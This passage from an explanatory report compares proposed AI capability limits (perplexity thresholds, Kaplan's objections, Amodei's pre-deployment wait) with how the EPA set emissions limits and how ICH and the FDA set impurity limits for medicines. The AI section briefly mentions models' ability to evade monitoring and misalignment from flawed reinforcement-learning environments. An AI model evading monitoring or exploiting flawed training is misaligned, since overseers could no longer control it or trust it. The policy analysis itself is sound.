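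Perplexity has a clear advantage over computation as the basis for a limit because it reflects much of the improvement from better algorithms. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quoted Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on. But the post noted that scores depend on the training data and on how the developer divides text into pieces, which makes companies hard to compare.

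Perplexity also has no direct connection to harm. Anyone basing a limit on tolerable harm would need to know which dangerous abilities appear at each score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted where those abilities would appear on OpenAI's graph.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded to Pachocki's proposal with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

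First, loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

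Second, companies could cheat with almost no downside by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but it is just as capable. Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the time before the next limit finding better ways to train models.

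The first objection is strong, but it doesn't make a limit useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability of downloadable models with the same perplexity rose over time, about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models (95% range 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies, a fixed limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially if the limit made companies put more effort into other kinds of training.

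Kaplan would track three other measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is the most closely connected to a safeguard, and it fits OpenAI's idea for a first threshold. OpenAI's proposed safety documentation for reinforcement learning would also cover part of what perplexity misses. The two companies therefore disagree more about how to measure capability than about whether safeguards should limit it.

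### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow AI's improvement so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Two months later, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent fully recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Amodei wrote that good choices could make the risks "very small" but never zero, and did not specify what level would be small enough.

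The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own trial period, announced with its training delay, is 14 days.

The length of the wait could greatly affect how quickly a company develops new models. In an invented example, a company takes 120 days to develop each model with the help of the previous one, and this work stops completely during the wait. A 14-day wait makes each cycle about 12% longer, while a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

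A fixed wait gives safeguards time to improve but doesn't require them to. If staff find a serious flaw in a model on day 89, a 90-day rule alone would still let the company start using the model two days later. Under OpenAI's principle, if the flaw left the safeguards insufficient, the company would have to fix it first. Amodei's plan would have to rely on its risk assessments and audits to delay use of such a model, and legislators would have to decide what result should make a company wait.

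## How were emissions limits set?

US legislators have faced similar decisions about air pollution since 1970, when Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act. The Act bases some limits on tolerable harm and others on what is feasible. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets most of these limits. For toxic pollutants, Congress tried harm-based limits for twenty years and then combined the two approaches.

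| Limit | What it covers | How the level is chosen | Where cost comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| National air quality standards | Outdoor air | Health, with a margin of safety | How and when each area complies |
| Standards for new plants | Emissions from new factories and power plants | Best system already shown to work | The level itself |
| Toxic pollutants, first stage | Emissions from each type of plant | What the cleanest plants achieve | Only in going beyond the minimum |
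| Toxic pollutants, second stage | The risk that remains | Health first, then other factors | Only once the risk is acceptable |
| Car standards of 1970 | Exhaust from new cars | A 90% cut, based on air quality goals | The deadlines |

### Air quality standards

National air quality standards limit the concentration of common pollutants, such as ozone and fine particles (soot), in outdoor air. Congress told EPA to choose levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that EPA reviews the evidence on health effects, identifies the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, and sets the limit somewhat lower. The margin of safety comes from engineering, and Thompson's *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation* calls its use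 in a public health standard novel.

The case began after EPA tightened its standards for ozone and particles in 1997. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states argued that the agency should have considered the cost, partly because a very strict standard could close whole industries and make their workers poor and therefore ill. The Court accepted that this could happen, but all nine justices agreed that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these standards. Congress had explicitly mentioned cost in many other parts of the Act, so the majority found it implausible that the modest words "adequate margin" were meant to include it here.

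Even when EPA excludes cost, the right level isn't obvious. Ozone and fine particles appear to do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the evidence doesn't show a safe level. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer wrote that EPA doesn't have to eliminate every risk. It can consider how severe the effects are, how many people suffer them, how uncertain the estimates are, and how much risk the public ordinarily tolerates in that setting. Breyer noted that people call football equipment safe even though they would never accept the same risk from drinking water. An air quality standard is therefore harm-anchored, but EPA sets it by judgement rather than by a fixed number of tolerable deaths.

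Outsiders can still check that judgement to some extent, because independent scientists advise EPA in public. In 2024, EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the advisers had all agreed 12 was too high. Most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. EPA chose the middle of the majority's range.

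Under President Trump, EPA later asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to strike down the agency's own standard. According to Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, EPA argued, among other things, that its previous leaders had been unreasonable to ignore the cost to businesses. The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026, so the limit is still 9. In July, another federal court gave EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that violate the limit, as the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity announced in *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

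Cost does matter once EPA has set a standard. States decide which polluters must cut their emissions and can choose the cheapest ways to do so. EPA can extend an area's deadline for meeting the standard to as late as ten years after it lists the area as violating the standard, depending partly on whether controls are available and feasible. Congress can also grant more time, as it did in 1981 when it gave steelmakers up to three extra years.

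An area can therefore exceed the limit for years because compliance is difficult, but the limit stays the same, so the shortfall remains visible. If a city's air contains 11 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, residents can see that it is above the 9 that EPA considers safe. If EPA had raised the limit to 11 because the city couldn't meet it, the same air would appear safe.

### What the cleanest plants achieve

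Other parts of the Act base limits on what polluters can achieve. For certain new factories and power plants, EPA chooses the best system for reducing emissions that has already been shown to work, taking cost into account.

For toxic pollutants, the U.S. Code requires a new plant to control emissions at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12% of plants of their type.

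Suppose an industry has 50 plants. The best 12% are the six cleanest, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 kilograms of a toxic chemical per tonne of product. Their average is 4 kilograms, so EPA can't set a limit above that for existing plants. A typical plant that emits 20 kilograms would have to cut its emissions by at least 80%. Even two of the six cleanest plants would have to improve. A new plant could emit no more than 2 kilograms.

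This is a fairly strict test of feasibility. EPA can see what a company's competitors have already done, so it doesn't rely on what the company says it can afford. Cost can't justify relaxing the minimum, but EPA may consider it when deciding whether to require more.

Matching the cleanest plants in an industry won't make the others safe if every plant is dangerous. The limit is also only as good as the best existing controls, which companies have little reason to improve. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that even rules requiring regular upgrades to the best available technology generally don't reward a company for inventing something better.

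### Seven standards in twenty years

Congress adopted this method in 1990, after a health-based approach had produced few standards. The 1970 law required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set limits that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) reports that EPA had set standards for only seven substances by 1990.

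The law's wording probably contributed to the delay. Nearly all the pollutants EPA listed cause cancer and have no known safe level. If any exposure carries some risk, the "ample margin of safety" the law required could mean no emissions at all. After listing a pollutant, EPA had a fixed period to set a standard or find that the substance wasn't hazardous. Listing a pollutant could therefore commit the agency to closing an industry.

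EPA faced this problem in 1975 with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. It considered banning emissions completely, but thought that removing a risk of unknown size did not justify closing the industry. Instead, it decided to require the lowest emissions that the best available technology could achieve, as long as the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

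The limit that followed in 1976 was expected to cut emissions by 95%. EPA estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, so the new limit would leave up to about one a year. But EPA didn't use this estimate to set the limit, and it didn't say whether one cancer a year was acceptable.

An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing a stricter limit and an eventual goal of zero emissions. EPA took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985 because parts of it would be unreasonably expensive and no technology had been shown to consistently cut emissions below the existing standard.

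### The vinyl chloride ruling

The Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal, arguing that EPA had to ban emissions of any pollutant without a known safe level. EPA argued that it could rely on the best available technology. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

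At the hearing, a judge asked EPA's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and further cuts would cost far too much for the benefit. People would almost certainly still be harmed at 99. The court concluded that EPA had "simply substituted technological feasibility for health".

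The court told EPA to make the decision in two steps:

1. Decide what level of emissions is safe, considering only the risk to health. Safe doesn't have to mean free of risk, but EPA must decide which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". If no level is acceptable, the limit must be zero.
2. Decide whether to go lower to provide an ample margin of safety. Here EPA may consider cost and feasibility.

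Feasibility can justify not lowering a limit further once it is below the safe level, but it can never justify a limit above that level. The "as low as reasonably practicable" rule in other industries works the same way.

### The benzene rule

EPA first applied the two steps to benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) introduced two benchmarks. The first is a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, which EPA would ordinarily treat as the highest acceptable risk. EPA calculates this risk as if that person breathed the most polluted air near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years, so it probably overstates anyone's real risk. The second is a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, and EPA tries to keep as many people as possible below it.

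EPA had considered simpler rules, such as a maximum of one cancer case a year or a fixed limit of 1 in a million on the most exposed person's cancer risk. It decided that no single number was enough. A limit on individual risk could allow many cases if a large population lived nearby, while a limit on total cases could leave a few people at high risk.

To choose the first benchmark, EPA surveyed the risks that people already face, which ranged from a 1 in 10 to a 1 in 10 million lifetime chance of early death. The survey didn't identify an acceptable level. EPA chose 1 in 10,000 because it was lower than many everyday risks and consistent with the agency's earlier decisions. Many other industries have also based their risk limits largely on precedent.

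For example, EPA applied the two steps to plants that recover chemicals from the gas released when coal is turned into coke. Without new controls, the most exposed person had a lifetime cancer risk of 7 in 1,000, or 70 times the benchmark. EPA expected the plants to cause about two cancer cases a year nationwide.

EPA required the plants to enclose their tanks and process vessels and to recover or destroy the escaping gas. This would cut emissions by about 97%, lower the highest individual risk to 2 in 10,000, and reduce the number of cases to one every 20 years. About 100 people would still face a risk above 1 in 10,000, but the risk would be below 1 in a million for more than 99% of the 70 million people in EPA's model.

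EPA then considered stricter controls, which would have cost an extra $8.8 million a year and might not have worked. They would have reduced cases to about one every 33 years, without lowering the highest individual risk. Each case prevented would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and EPA decided against the controls.

The remaining risk was still twice the first benchmark, but EPA accepted it because the estimates were uncertain and probably too high. EPA was more lenient on benzene leaks from valves, pumps and other equipment. It estimated the highest risk under the existing rules at 6 in 10,000, and the next level of controls would have cost about $75 million a year and might not have been feasible. EPA had new evidence that leaks were much smaller than it had assumed, and thought the actual risk would be close to 1 in 10,000. But it left the rules unchanged without producing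 a better estimate.

EPA may have been right about the leaks, but in both cases it found the remaining risk acceptable at about the point where further controls became expensive or unproven. Even when an agency must consider health first, feasibility can still influence what it considers safe. The requirement does force the agency to publish and defend a risk estimate, which EPA had avoided doing for vinyl chloride.

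### Technology first, remaining risk later

The two-step method was still slow, because EPA had to assess the risks of each pollutant before it could require anything. In 1990, Congress reversed the order. It listed the hazardous pollutants itself (191, according to a summary of *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*) and told EPA to set limits first, based on the cleanest plants. EPA would later assess the remaining risk and tighten the limits if necessary, generally within eight years.

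In the invented example, the first stage limits existing plants to 4 kilograms per tonne. Suppose EPA later finds that this leaves the most exposed neighbour with a lifetime cancer risk of 3 in 10,000. If EPA applies the benzene benchmark strictly, it must cut the limit to about 1.3 kilograms per tonne, even though no plant has achieved that. If the remaining risk is instead 5 in 100,000, EPA can accept it and then consider whether further cuts are worth the cost.

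The first stage doesn't require anyone to estimate how many people a pollutant will harm, so it is much faster, and it probably prevented more harm than waiting for a complete risk assessment of each substance would have. But people may live with an unacceptable risk until the second stage. EPA set technology-based limits for organic chemical plants in 1994 but didn't propose its decision on the remaining risk until 2006, in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Organic Hazardous Air Pollutants*.

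Companies can also get more time after EPA tightens a limit. In July 2025, President Trump granted a two-year exemption from tighter standards to plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas (Kann, 2025, *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules*).

### The 90% cut for cars

For cars, Congress based its target on harm, though manufacturers didn't yet know how to meet it. The 1970 law required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 1975 than 1970 models did. It required the same cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976, compared with 1971 models.

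Government scientists derived the 90% figure from health-based air quality goals. They compared the worst pollution measured in cities with the level they thought healthy, allowed for growth in traffic, and assumed that pollution would fall in proportion to emissions. In a hypothetical city where the air contains five times the healthy level of a pollutant, all of it from cars, and traffic will double, each car can emit only a tenth as much as before, a 90% cut. The calculation was crude, particularly for ozone, which forms through complicated reactions between other pollutants.

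*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as setting a standard that companies can't meet with existing technology. Congress did this deliberately. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, told colleagues that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Another senator warned that the standards could force the car industry out of existence.

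Breyer's opinion in *Whitman* gives a reason for ignoring cost in such a law. Meeting a technology-forcing limit requires inventions that don't exist yet, so any estimate of the cost is speculative, and arguments over those estimates could delay the limit for years.

Congress did allow EPA to suspend the standards for one year if manufacturers couldn't meet them, so EPA had to find out what was feasible. This was difficult because, as Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*, a legal settlement had barred carmakers since 1969 from sharing their research on emissions controls. EPA carried out its own assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975.

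### The court case and the catalytic converter

Manufacturers asked for the one-year suspension, and EPA refused in 1972. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA because it hadn't shown that its predictions about the technology were reliable. The court also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly refusing a delay might leave manufacturers unable to sell cars, with serious effects on the economy, while wrongly granting one would make a single year's cars dirtier than necessary.

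EPA then granted the suspension and set intermediate limits for 1975 models. These were still strict enough that most new American cars that year had catalytic converters. A converter contains a metal catalyst that helps carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen, producing mainly carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so in 1974 EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes. The car standards therefore helped start the removal of lead from petrol.

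More delays followed, and in 1977 Congress set new dates. Lee and colleagues give the limits in grams per mile:

| Pollutant | Limit equal to a 90% cut | Original date | Date it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Nitrogen oxides took longest partly because removing them requires a different chemical reaction, which takes away oxygen instead of adding it. In 1977, Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram per mile, effective from 1981. In 1990, it ordered a further 60% cut, which restored the original limit of 0.4 from 1994.

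The deadlines set in 1970 were clearly unrealistic, but the delays mostly left the targets unchanged, so manufacturers still had to work towards the full 90% cut. A limit based on what engines could achieve in 1970 would have given them much less reason to develop converters. Standards later went beyond the original goal. By 2026, new cars were 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026).

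### Why cars succeeded and airbags stalled

The history of airbags suggests that a demanding target isn't enough. In 1970, US safety regulators ordered carmakers to install automatic protection for front-seat passengers by July 1973 and for everyone by July 1974. They expected carmakers to use airbags. The industry had a working system by 1973, but the regulators repeatedly changed course and missed their goals.

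Gerard and Lave studied the emissions rules in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) and later compared them with the airbag rules. They argue that how regulators implement a technology-forcing policy strongly affects whether companies develop and adopt the technology. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of this work, the safety agency that set the airbag rules could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had good reason to keep lobbying it. EPA could suspend the emissions standards briefly, but longer delays required an act of Congress, which made its threat to enforce the standards more credible.

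Lee and colleagues think this explanation leaves out too much about the technology itself. Carmakers depended on outside suppliers for important parts of both systems, and the first versions needed a long period of further development. Earlier research by Lee and colleagues, which used patents to measure innovation, suggested that the emissions rules did increase it. They also warn that regulators who require technology that doesn't exist yet need to know what an industry can invent. If regulators misjudge this, companies may spend heavily on a technology that is unnecessarily expensive or fails to meet the goal.

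## How were safety limits for medicines set?

Regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to approve it. They may accept severe side effects from a cancer drug because the disease is worse. But impurities do patients no good. A tablet may contain traces of the solvents used to make it, or of chemicals that formed by accident, and manufacturers usually can't remove them completely. Regulators therefore have to decide how much of each impurity is tolerable, as EPA did for benzene in the air.

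Many of these limits come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on guidelines. ICH publishes its methods, so outsiders can trace a limit back to the original experiment.

### From mice to patients

The European Medicines Agency's edition of *ICH guideline Q3C (R8) on impurities* (2022) gives the method for solvents. Manufacturers should avoid the most dangerous solvents, such as benzene, unless they are needed to make a medicine that offers a significant advance. Up to 50 milligrams a day of the least toxic, such as ethanol, needs no justification. Most of the solvents in between have a permitted daily exposure, the most a patient should take in each day.

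Toxicologists start from the highest dose at which the animals in a study showed no significant effect. They scale it up to a person who weighs 50 kg, then divide by five factors that allow for what the study can't show:

*permitted daily exposure = no-effect dose per kg × 50 kg ÷ (F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5)*

The guideline works through a study of acetonitrile, a common solvent, in mice:

| Factor | What it allows for | Range | Value for acetonitrile |
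|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Differences between species | 2 (dogs) to 12 (mice) | 12 |
| F2 | Differences between people | Always 10 | 10 |
| F3 | Short studies | 1 to 10 | 5, because the study lasted 13 weeks |
| F4 | Severe effects, such as birth defects | 1 to 10 | 1, because there were none |
| F5 | Failure to find a dose with no effect | 1 to 10 | 1, because the study found one |

The mice showed no effect at 50.7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 2,535 milligrams a day for a 50 kg person. Dividing this by 600, the product of the factors, gives a permitted exposure of 4.225 milligrams a day, which the guideline gives as 4.22. Its table of limits lists 4.1 instead, without explanation. The 3% difference hardly matters when one of the factors is a round 10, but readers can find it only because the calculation is public.

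Some of the factors have a firmer basis than others. The factor of 12 for mice is based on surface area. Under the guideline's formula, a 28-gram mouse has about 12 times as much surface area per kilogram as a 50 kg person. The factor of 10 for differences between people is a convention that ICH applies to every solvent. The choice of 50 kg adds some caution, since a 70 kg person would have a higher limit of 5.9 milligrams.

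Toxicologists look for a dose that they expect to harm nobody and then add a margin, so the value judgement is how large to make the margin. This calculation doesn't depend on what a factory can achieve or what purification costs, and it doesn't include a tolerable number of injuries.

ICH has changed these limits when the evidence changed. It revised the limit for tetrahydrofuran in 2002, after new studies found kidney tumours in male rats and liver tumours in female mice. In 2018 it changed the limit for ethylene glycol to match an earlier published calculation, then restored the previous limit a year later after searching its archives.

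### What manufacturers can achieve

Feasibility becomes a factor when a company applies the limit to a particular medicine. The simplest way to apply it is to assume that patients take 10 grams of the product a day. For acetonitrile, the daily limit of 4.1 milligrams in 10 grams of product is 410 parts per million, and a company can use any ingredient that contains less than that without further calculation.

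If patients take less than 10 grams of a medicine a day, the company can instead add up the actual amounts of solvent. One of the guideline's examples is a medicine with a daily dose of 5 grams. Two of its three ingredients contain 800 parts per million of the solvent acetonitrile, but a patient would take in only 3.64 milligrams of it a day, which is within the limit. To use this method, the company must have reduced the solvent to "the practical minimum", so a company that could easily get down to 1 milligram isn't supposed to stop at 3.64 just because that amount is safe.

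In another example, one ingredient contains more solvent, which brings the total to 5.08 milligrams. The company can test whether some of the solvent disappears during production. If it doesn't, the company must try to remove the solvent. If that also fails, the company may in exceptional cases describe its efforts and argue that the medicine's benefits justify the extra risk, but the difficulty of removing the solvent isn't enough by itself.

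ICH takes a similar approach to by-products of the chemical reactions that make a drug. Each medicine has a specification, a list of tests and limits that every batch must pass. Under guideline Q3A (EMA, 2006) and its companion on specifications, Q6A, a company can set a limit no higher than safety data justify. The company's manufacturing record can then make the limit stricter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety data support up to 0.5% of an impurity and a factory's batches contain between 0.1% and 0.2%. A regulator might set the limit at 0.25%. A batch with 0.4% would probably hurt nobody, but it would suggest that something had gone wrong in the factory. If the batches instead contained 0.7%, the limit would be 0.5%, and the company would have to improve its process before it could sell the medicine.

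As a result, a company with an excellent process can end up with a stricter limit than a less careful competitor, and may have to destroy safe batches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now puts less weight on manufacturing capability. Its *Assessing Impurity Acceptance Criteria as Part of Specifications* (2026) tells staff to consider mainly how an impurity affects patients, "as opposed to manufacturing process capability". *Exposure Based Limits for Controlling Impurities*, in American Pharmaceutical Review, points out that ICH also doesn't expect companies to tighten a limit for metals to match what their process can do.

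FDA makes an exception when it knows little about the harm an impurity might cause. Some biotechnology products contain impurities that scientists can't isolate or fully identify, so nobody can be sure what they do to patients. In those cases, FDA staff consider both the possible effect on patients and what the manufacturer can achieve.

### Impurities with no known safe dose

The method for solvents assumes that a small enough dose is harmless. Regulators don't usually assume this about mutagenic impurities, which damage DNA and may therefore cause cancer. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023) instead bases their limits on a tolerable level of risk. If nobody has studied whether one of these impurities causes cancer, the usual limit for long-term treatment is 1.5 micrograms (millionths of a gram) a day, which corresponds to an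 extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for someone who takes the medicine every day for 70 years.

The figure comes from experiments on chemicals that cause cancer. Researchers take the dose that gives tumours to half the animals, using the most sensitive species and the most sensitive part of the body. They assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, so they divide that dose by 50,000 to get from a risk of 1 in 2 to 1 in 100,000. For example, if a chemical gave half the animals tumours at 1.5 milligrams per kilogram a day (an invented figure), the equivalent for a 50 kg person would be 75 milligrams a day, and dividing by 50,000 gives 1.5 micrograms a day.

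Assuming that risk is proportional to dose is probably too pessimistic for many chemicals, because the body can break down small amounts or repair the damage they cause. ICH calls the calculation "a highly hypothetical concept" and thinks the real increase in risk is most likely much less than 1 in 100,000. A company with good evidence of a harmless dose can use the method for solvents instead.

ICH also assumes that only the total dose matters. At 1.5 micrograms a day, a patient takes in 38.3 milligrams over 70 years. Someone who needs a medicine for up to ten years can therefore take in 10 micrograms a day and stay within that total. For treatment of up to a month, the limit would be nearly 1,300 micrograms a day by the same arithmetic, but ICH allows only 120. This limit keeps the risk near 1 in a million, the level ICH uses for early clinical trials, when nobody yet knows whether the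 medicine works.

The limit applies to each impurity separately, so a medicine with two of them could contain 3 micrograms in total. If the specification lists three or more, ICH caps their sum at 5 micrograms a day for long-term treatment. This cap stops individually tolerable risks from adding up, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep" in AI.

No experiment could show that 1 in 100,000 is the right level of risk. It lies between the two benchmarks that EPA uses for cancer from air pollution, and ICH defends it by noting that more than one person in three develops cancer anyway. Companies can argue for higher limits in medicines for severe diseases or for people with few alternatives, because these patients have more to gain, and the guideline doesn't cover drugs for advanced cancer at all. If a medicine itself damages DNA at normal doses, the company can treat a mutagenic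 impurity as an ordinary one, because it would add little to the risk. Some AI developers reason the same way about how much risk their models add to that from rivals' models.

For a few families of chemicals, even 1.5 micrograms is too much. One is the nitrosamines, some of which are extremely potent causes of cancer in animals.

### Nitrosamines and the 2018 recalls

Nitrosamines can form when chemicals called amines, which many drugs contain, react with traces of nitrite. In 2018, companies in several countries began recalling valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, because it contained a nitrosamine called NDMA. The problem was much wider than valsartan. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, lists safety alerts for valsartan and related drugs in 2018, for the diabetes drug metformin and the heartburn drug ranitidine in 2019, and for the stop-smoking drug varenicline in 2021.

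FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits* sets the limit for NDMA at 96 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day, about a sixteenth of the usual limit of 1.5 micrograms. But a limit protects patients only if someone tests for the impurity. FDA thinks better testing may be one reason companies have found nitrosamines in so many products.

### The exception for varenicline

On 2 July 2021, FDA announced that Pfizer was recalling nine lots of varenicline, sold as Chantix, because the tablets might contain too much of a nitrosamine that forms from the drug itself. FDA's limit was 37 nanograms a day. FDA had no data on whether this impurity causes cancer, so it calculated the limit from data on closely related chemicals.

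The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2021) reported that some lots contained 150 to 470 nanograms per tablet. Someone taking two tablets a day would have consumed 300 to 940 nanograms, or 8 to 25 times the limit. Pfizer stopped releasing new supplies until it could confirm acceptable levels, and by September it had recalled every lot.

On 16 July, FDA decided not to object if certain manufacturers temporarily sold tablets that exposed patients to up to 185 nanograms of the impurity a day, five times its limit. It also let Apotex import tablets from Canada. FDA wanted to keep the medicine available. It judged this safe enough because the extra cancer risk was minimal compared with a lifetime of exposure at 37 nanograms a day, and because the health benefits of stopping smoking outweighed the risk from the impurity.

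The arithmetic supports FDA on the first point. A person who took in 185 nanograms every day until the exception ended would have taken in about 54 micrograms in total, compared with about 945 micrograms over a lifetime at the ordinary limit. If only the total dose matters, as ICH assumes, that person would have used less than 6% of the lifetime allowance. Most people take varenicline for much less time than the exception lasted.

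FDA's announcements don't explain why it chose 185 nanograms. The figure may partly reflect what Apotex and other suppliers could achieve. But FDA didn't accept whatever companies were producing, since two of the contaminated tablets that UCSF described would have exceeded even the temporary limit.

Manufacturers' difficulties mattered here because a shortage would have hurt patients. If varenicline had treated a minor complaint, or if other suppliers had had plenty of tablets that met the limit, those difficulties would have been a much weaker reason to exceed it. FDA was weighing a small cancer risk against the risk that people would go on smoking.

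The exception lasted nearly ten months. On 5 May 2022, FDA announced that manufacturers could now supply enough varenicline at or below 37 nanograms, and that newly made tablets should meet that limit.

### A higher permanent limit

FDA's ordinary limit for the varenicline impurity is now 400 nanograms a day, more than twice the level it tolerated as an emergency measure in 2021. The least contaminated tablets that UCSF described would meet this limit.

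The change came from a new method of estimating the danger, which FDA published in August 2023. The method sorts nitrosamines into five categories by chemical structure, with limits from 26.5 to 1,500 nanograms a day, as RAPS's *FDA sets acceptable intake limits for nitrosamines* reported. Regulators had previously looked for a similar chemical that scientists had already studied. When they couldn't find a good match, they sometimes set very low limits that manufacturers struggled to meet.

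The new method therefore had a practical motive as well as a scientific one. But FDA still had to defend the 400 nanograms as safe, and chemists can check which category a molecule belongs to. The estimate could change again because it is a prediction, not the result of a cancer study on this impurity. For example, the structural method gave a limit of 100 nanograms for a nitrosamine that can form from the drug berotralstat, but in August 2026 FDA raised it to 1,500 based on data about the compound itself.

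A limit based on harm can change a lot even when the tolerable level of risk stays the same. For example, FDA raised its limit for an impurity in varenicline almost elevenfold because it lowered its estimate of how dangerous the impurity was.

### The temporary limits of 2026

FDA's general rule is that companies should not release medicines that exceed its nitrosamine limits. If enforcing a limit is likely to disrupt supplies, a company can contact FDA's drug shortage staff, who consider each case separately. When an exception covers several manufacturers, FDA publishes it as an interim limit. In July 2026, it listed interim limits for these medicines:

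| Medicine | Main use | Ordinary limit (nanograms a day) | Interim limit (nanograms a day) | Interim limit as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protriptyline | Depression | 26.5 | 3,000 | 113 |
| Fluoxetine | Depression | 100 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Nortriptyline | Depression | 26.5 | 600 | 23 |
| Amitriptyline | Depression | 26.5 | 450 | 17 |
| Ciprofloxacin | Bacterial infections | 1,500 | 12,000 | 8 |
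| Rifampin | Tuberculosis | 400 | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| Sertraline | Depression | 100 | 600 | 6 |
| Dorzolamide | Glaucoma | 100 | 500 | 5 |

Some of these exceptions are far larger than the one for varenicline. People often take antidepressants such as fluoxetine for years, but at fluoxetine's interim limit, a patient would use up the lifetime allowance in just under a year. After ten years, the theoretical cancer risk would be about 1 in 10,000. The real risk is probably lower, because the calculation is cautious and many tablets will contain less than the maximum. Stopping an antidepressant can also be dangerous.

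In a presentation, *FDA Nitrosamine Updates and Issues Observed*, FDA chemist Liang (2026) told companies that they can't use an interim limit to justify a permanent specification. FDA also doesn't accept the argument that patients will take a medicine only for a short time, although ICH allows for short-term use with most other mutagenic impurities.

Feasibility has more influence on the deadlines. When FDA decides how long companies have to fix a problem, it considers the danger to the public, the risk of shortages and how hard the fix is. New packaging may take much less time than a new formula. FDA originally wanted companies to submit the changes needed to control nitrosamines that form from the drugs themselves by 1 August 2025. In June 2025, it acknowledged that this was "not achievable" for all the products at risk, and asked companies that would miss the deadline for a progress report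 instead.

As with EPA's deadlines for cities with dirty air, the ordinary limit stays in place while companies get more time to meet it. The weakness is that FDA can keep extending the deadline. FDA ended the varenicline exception once manufacturers could meet the ordinary limit. But the current interim limits run until at least August 2027, and FDA intends only to reassess them by then. If it keeps renewing them, the limit that applies to patients' medicines in practice will be the one manufacturers can meet.

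## Is it a fault to base limits on what can be achieved?

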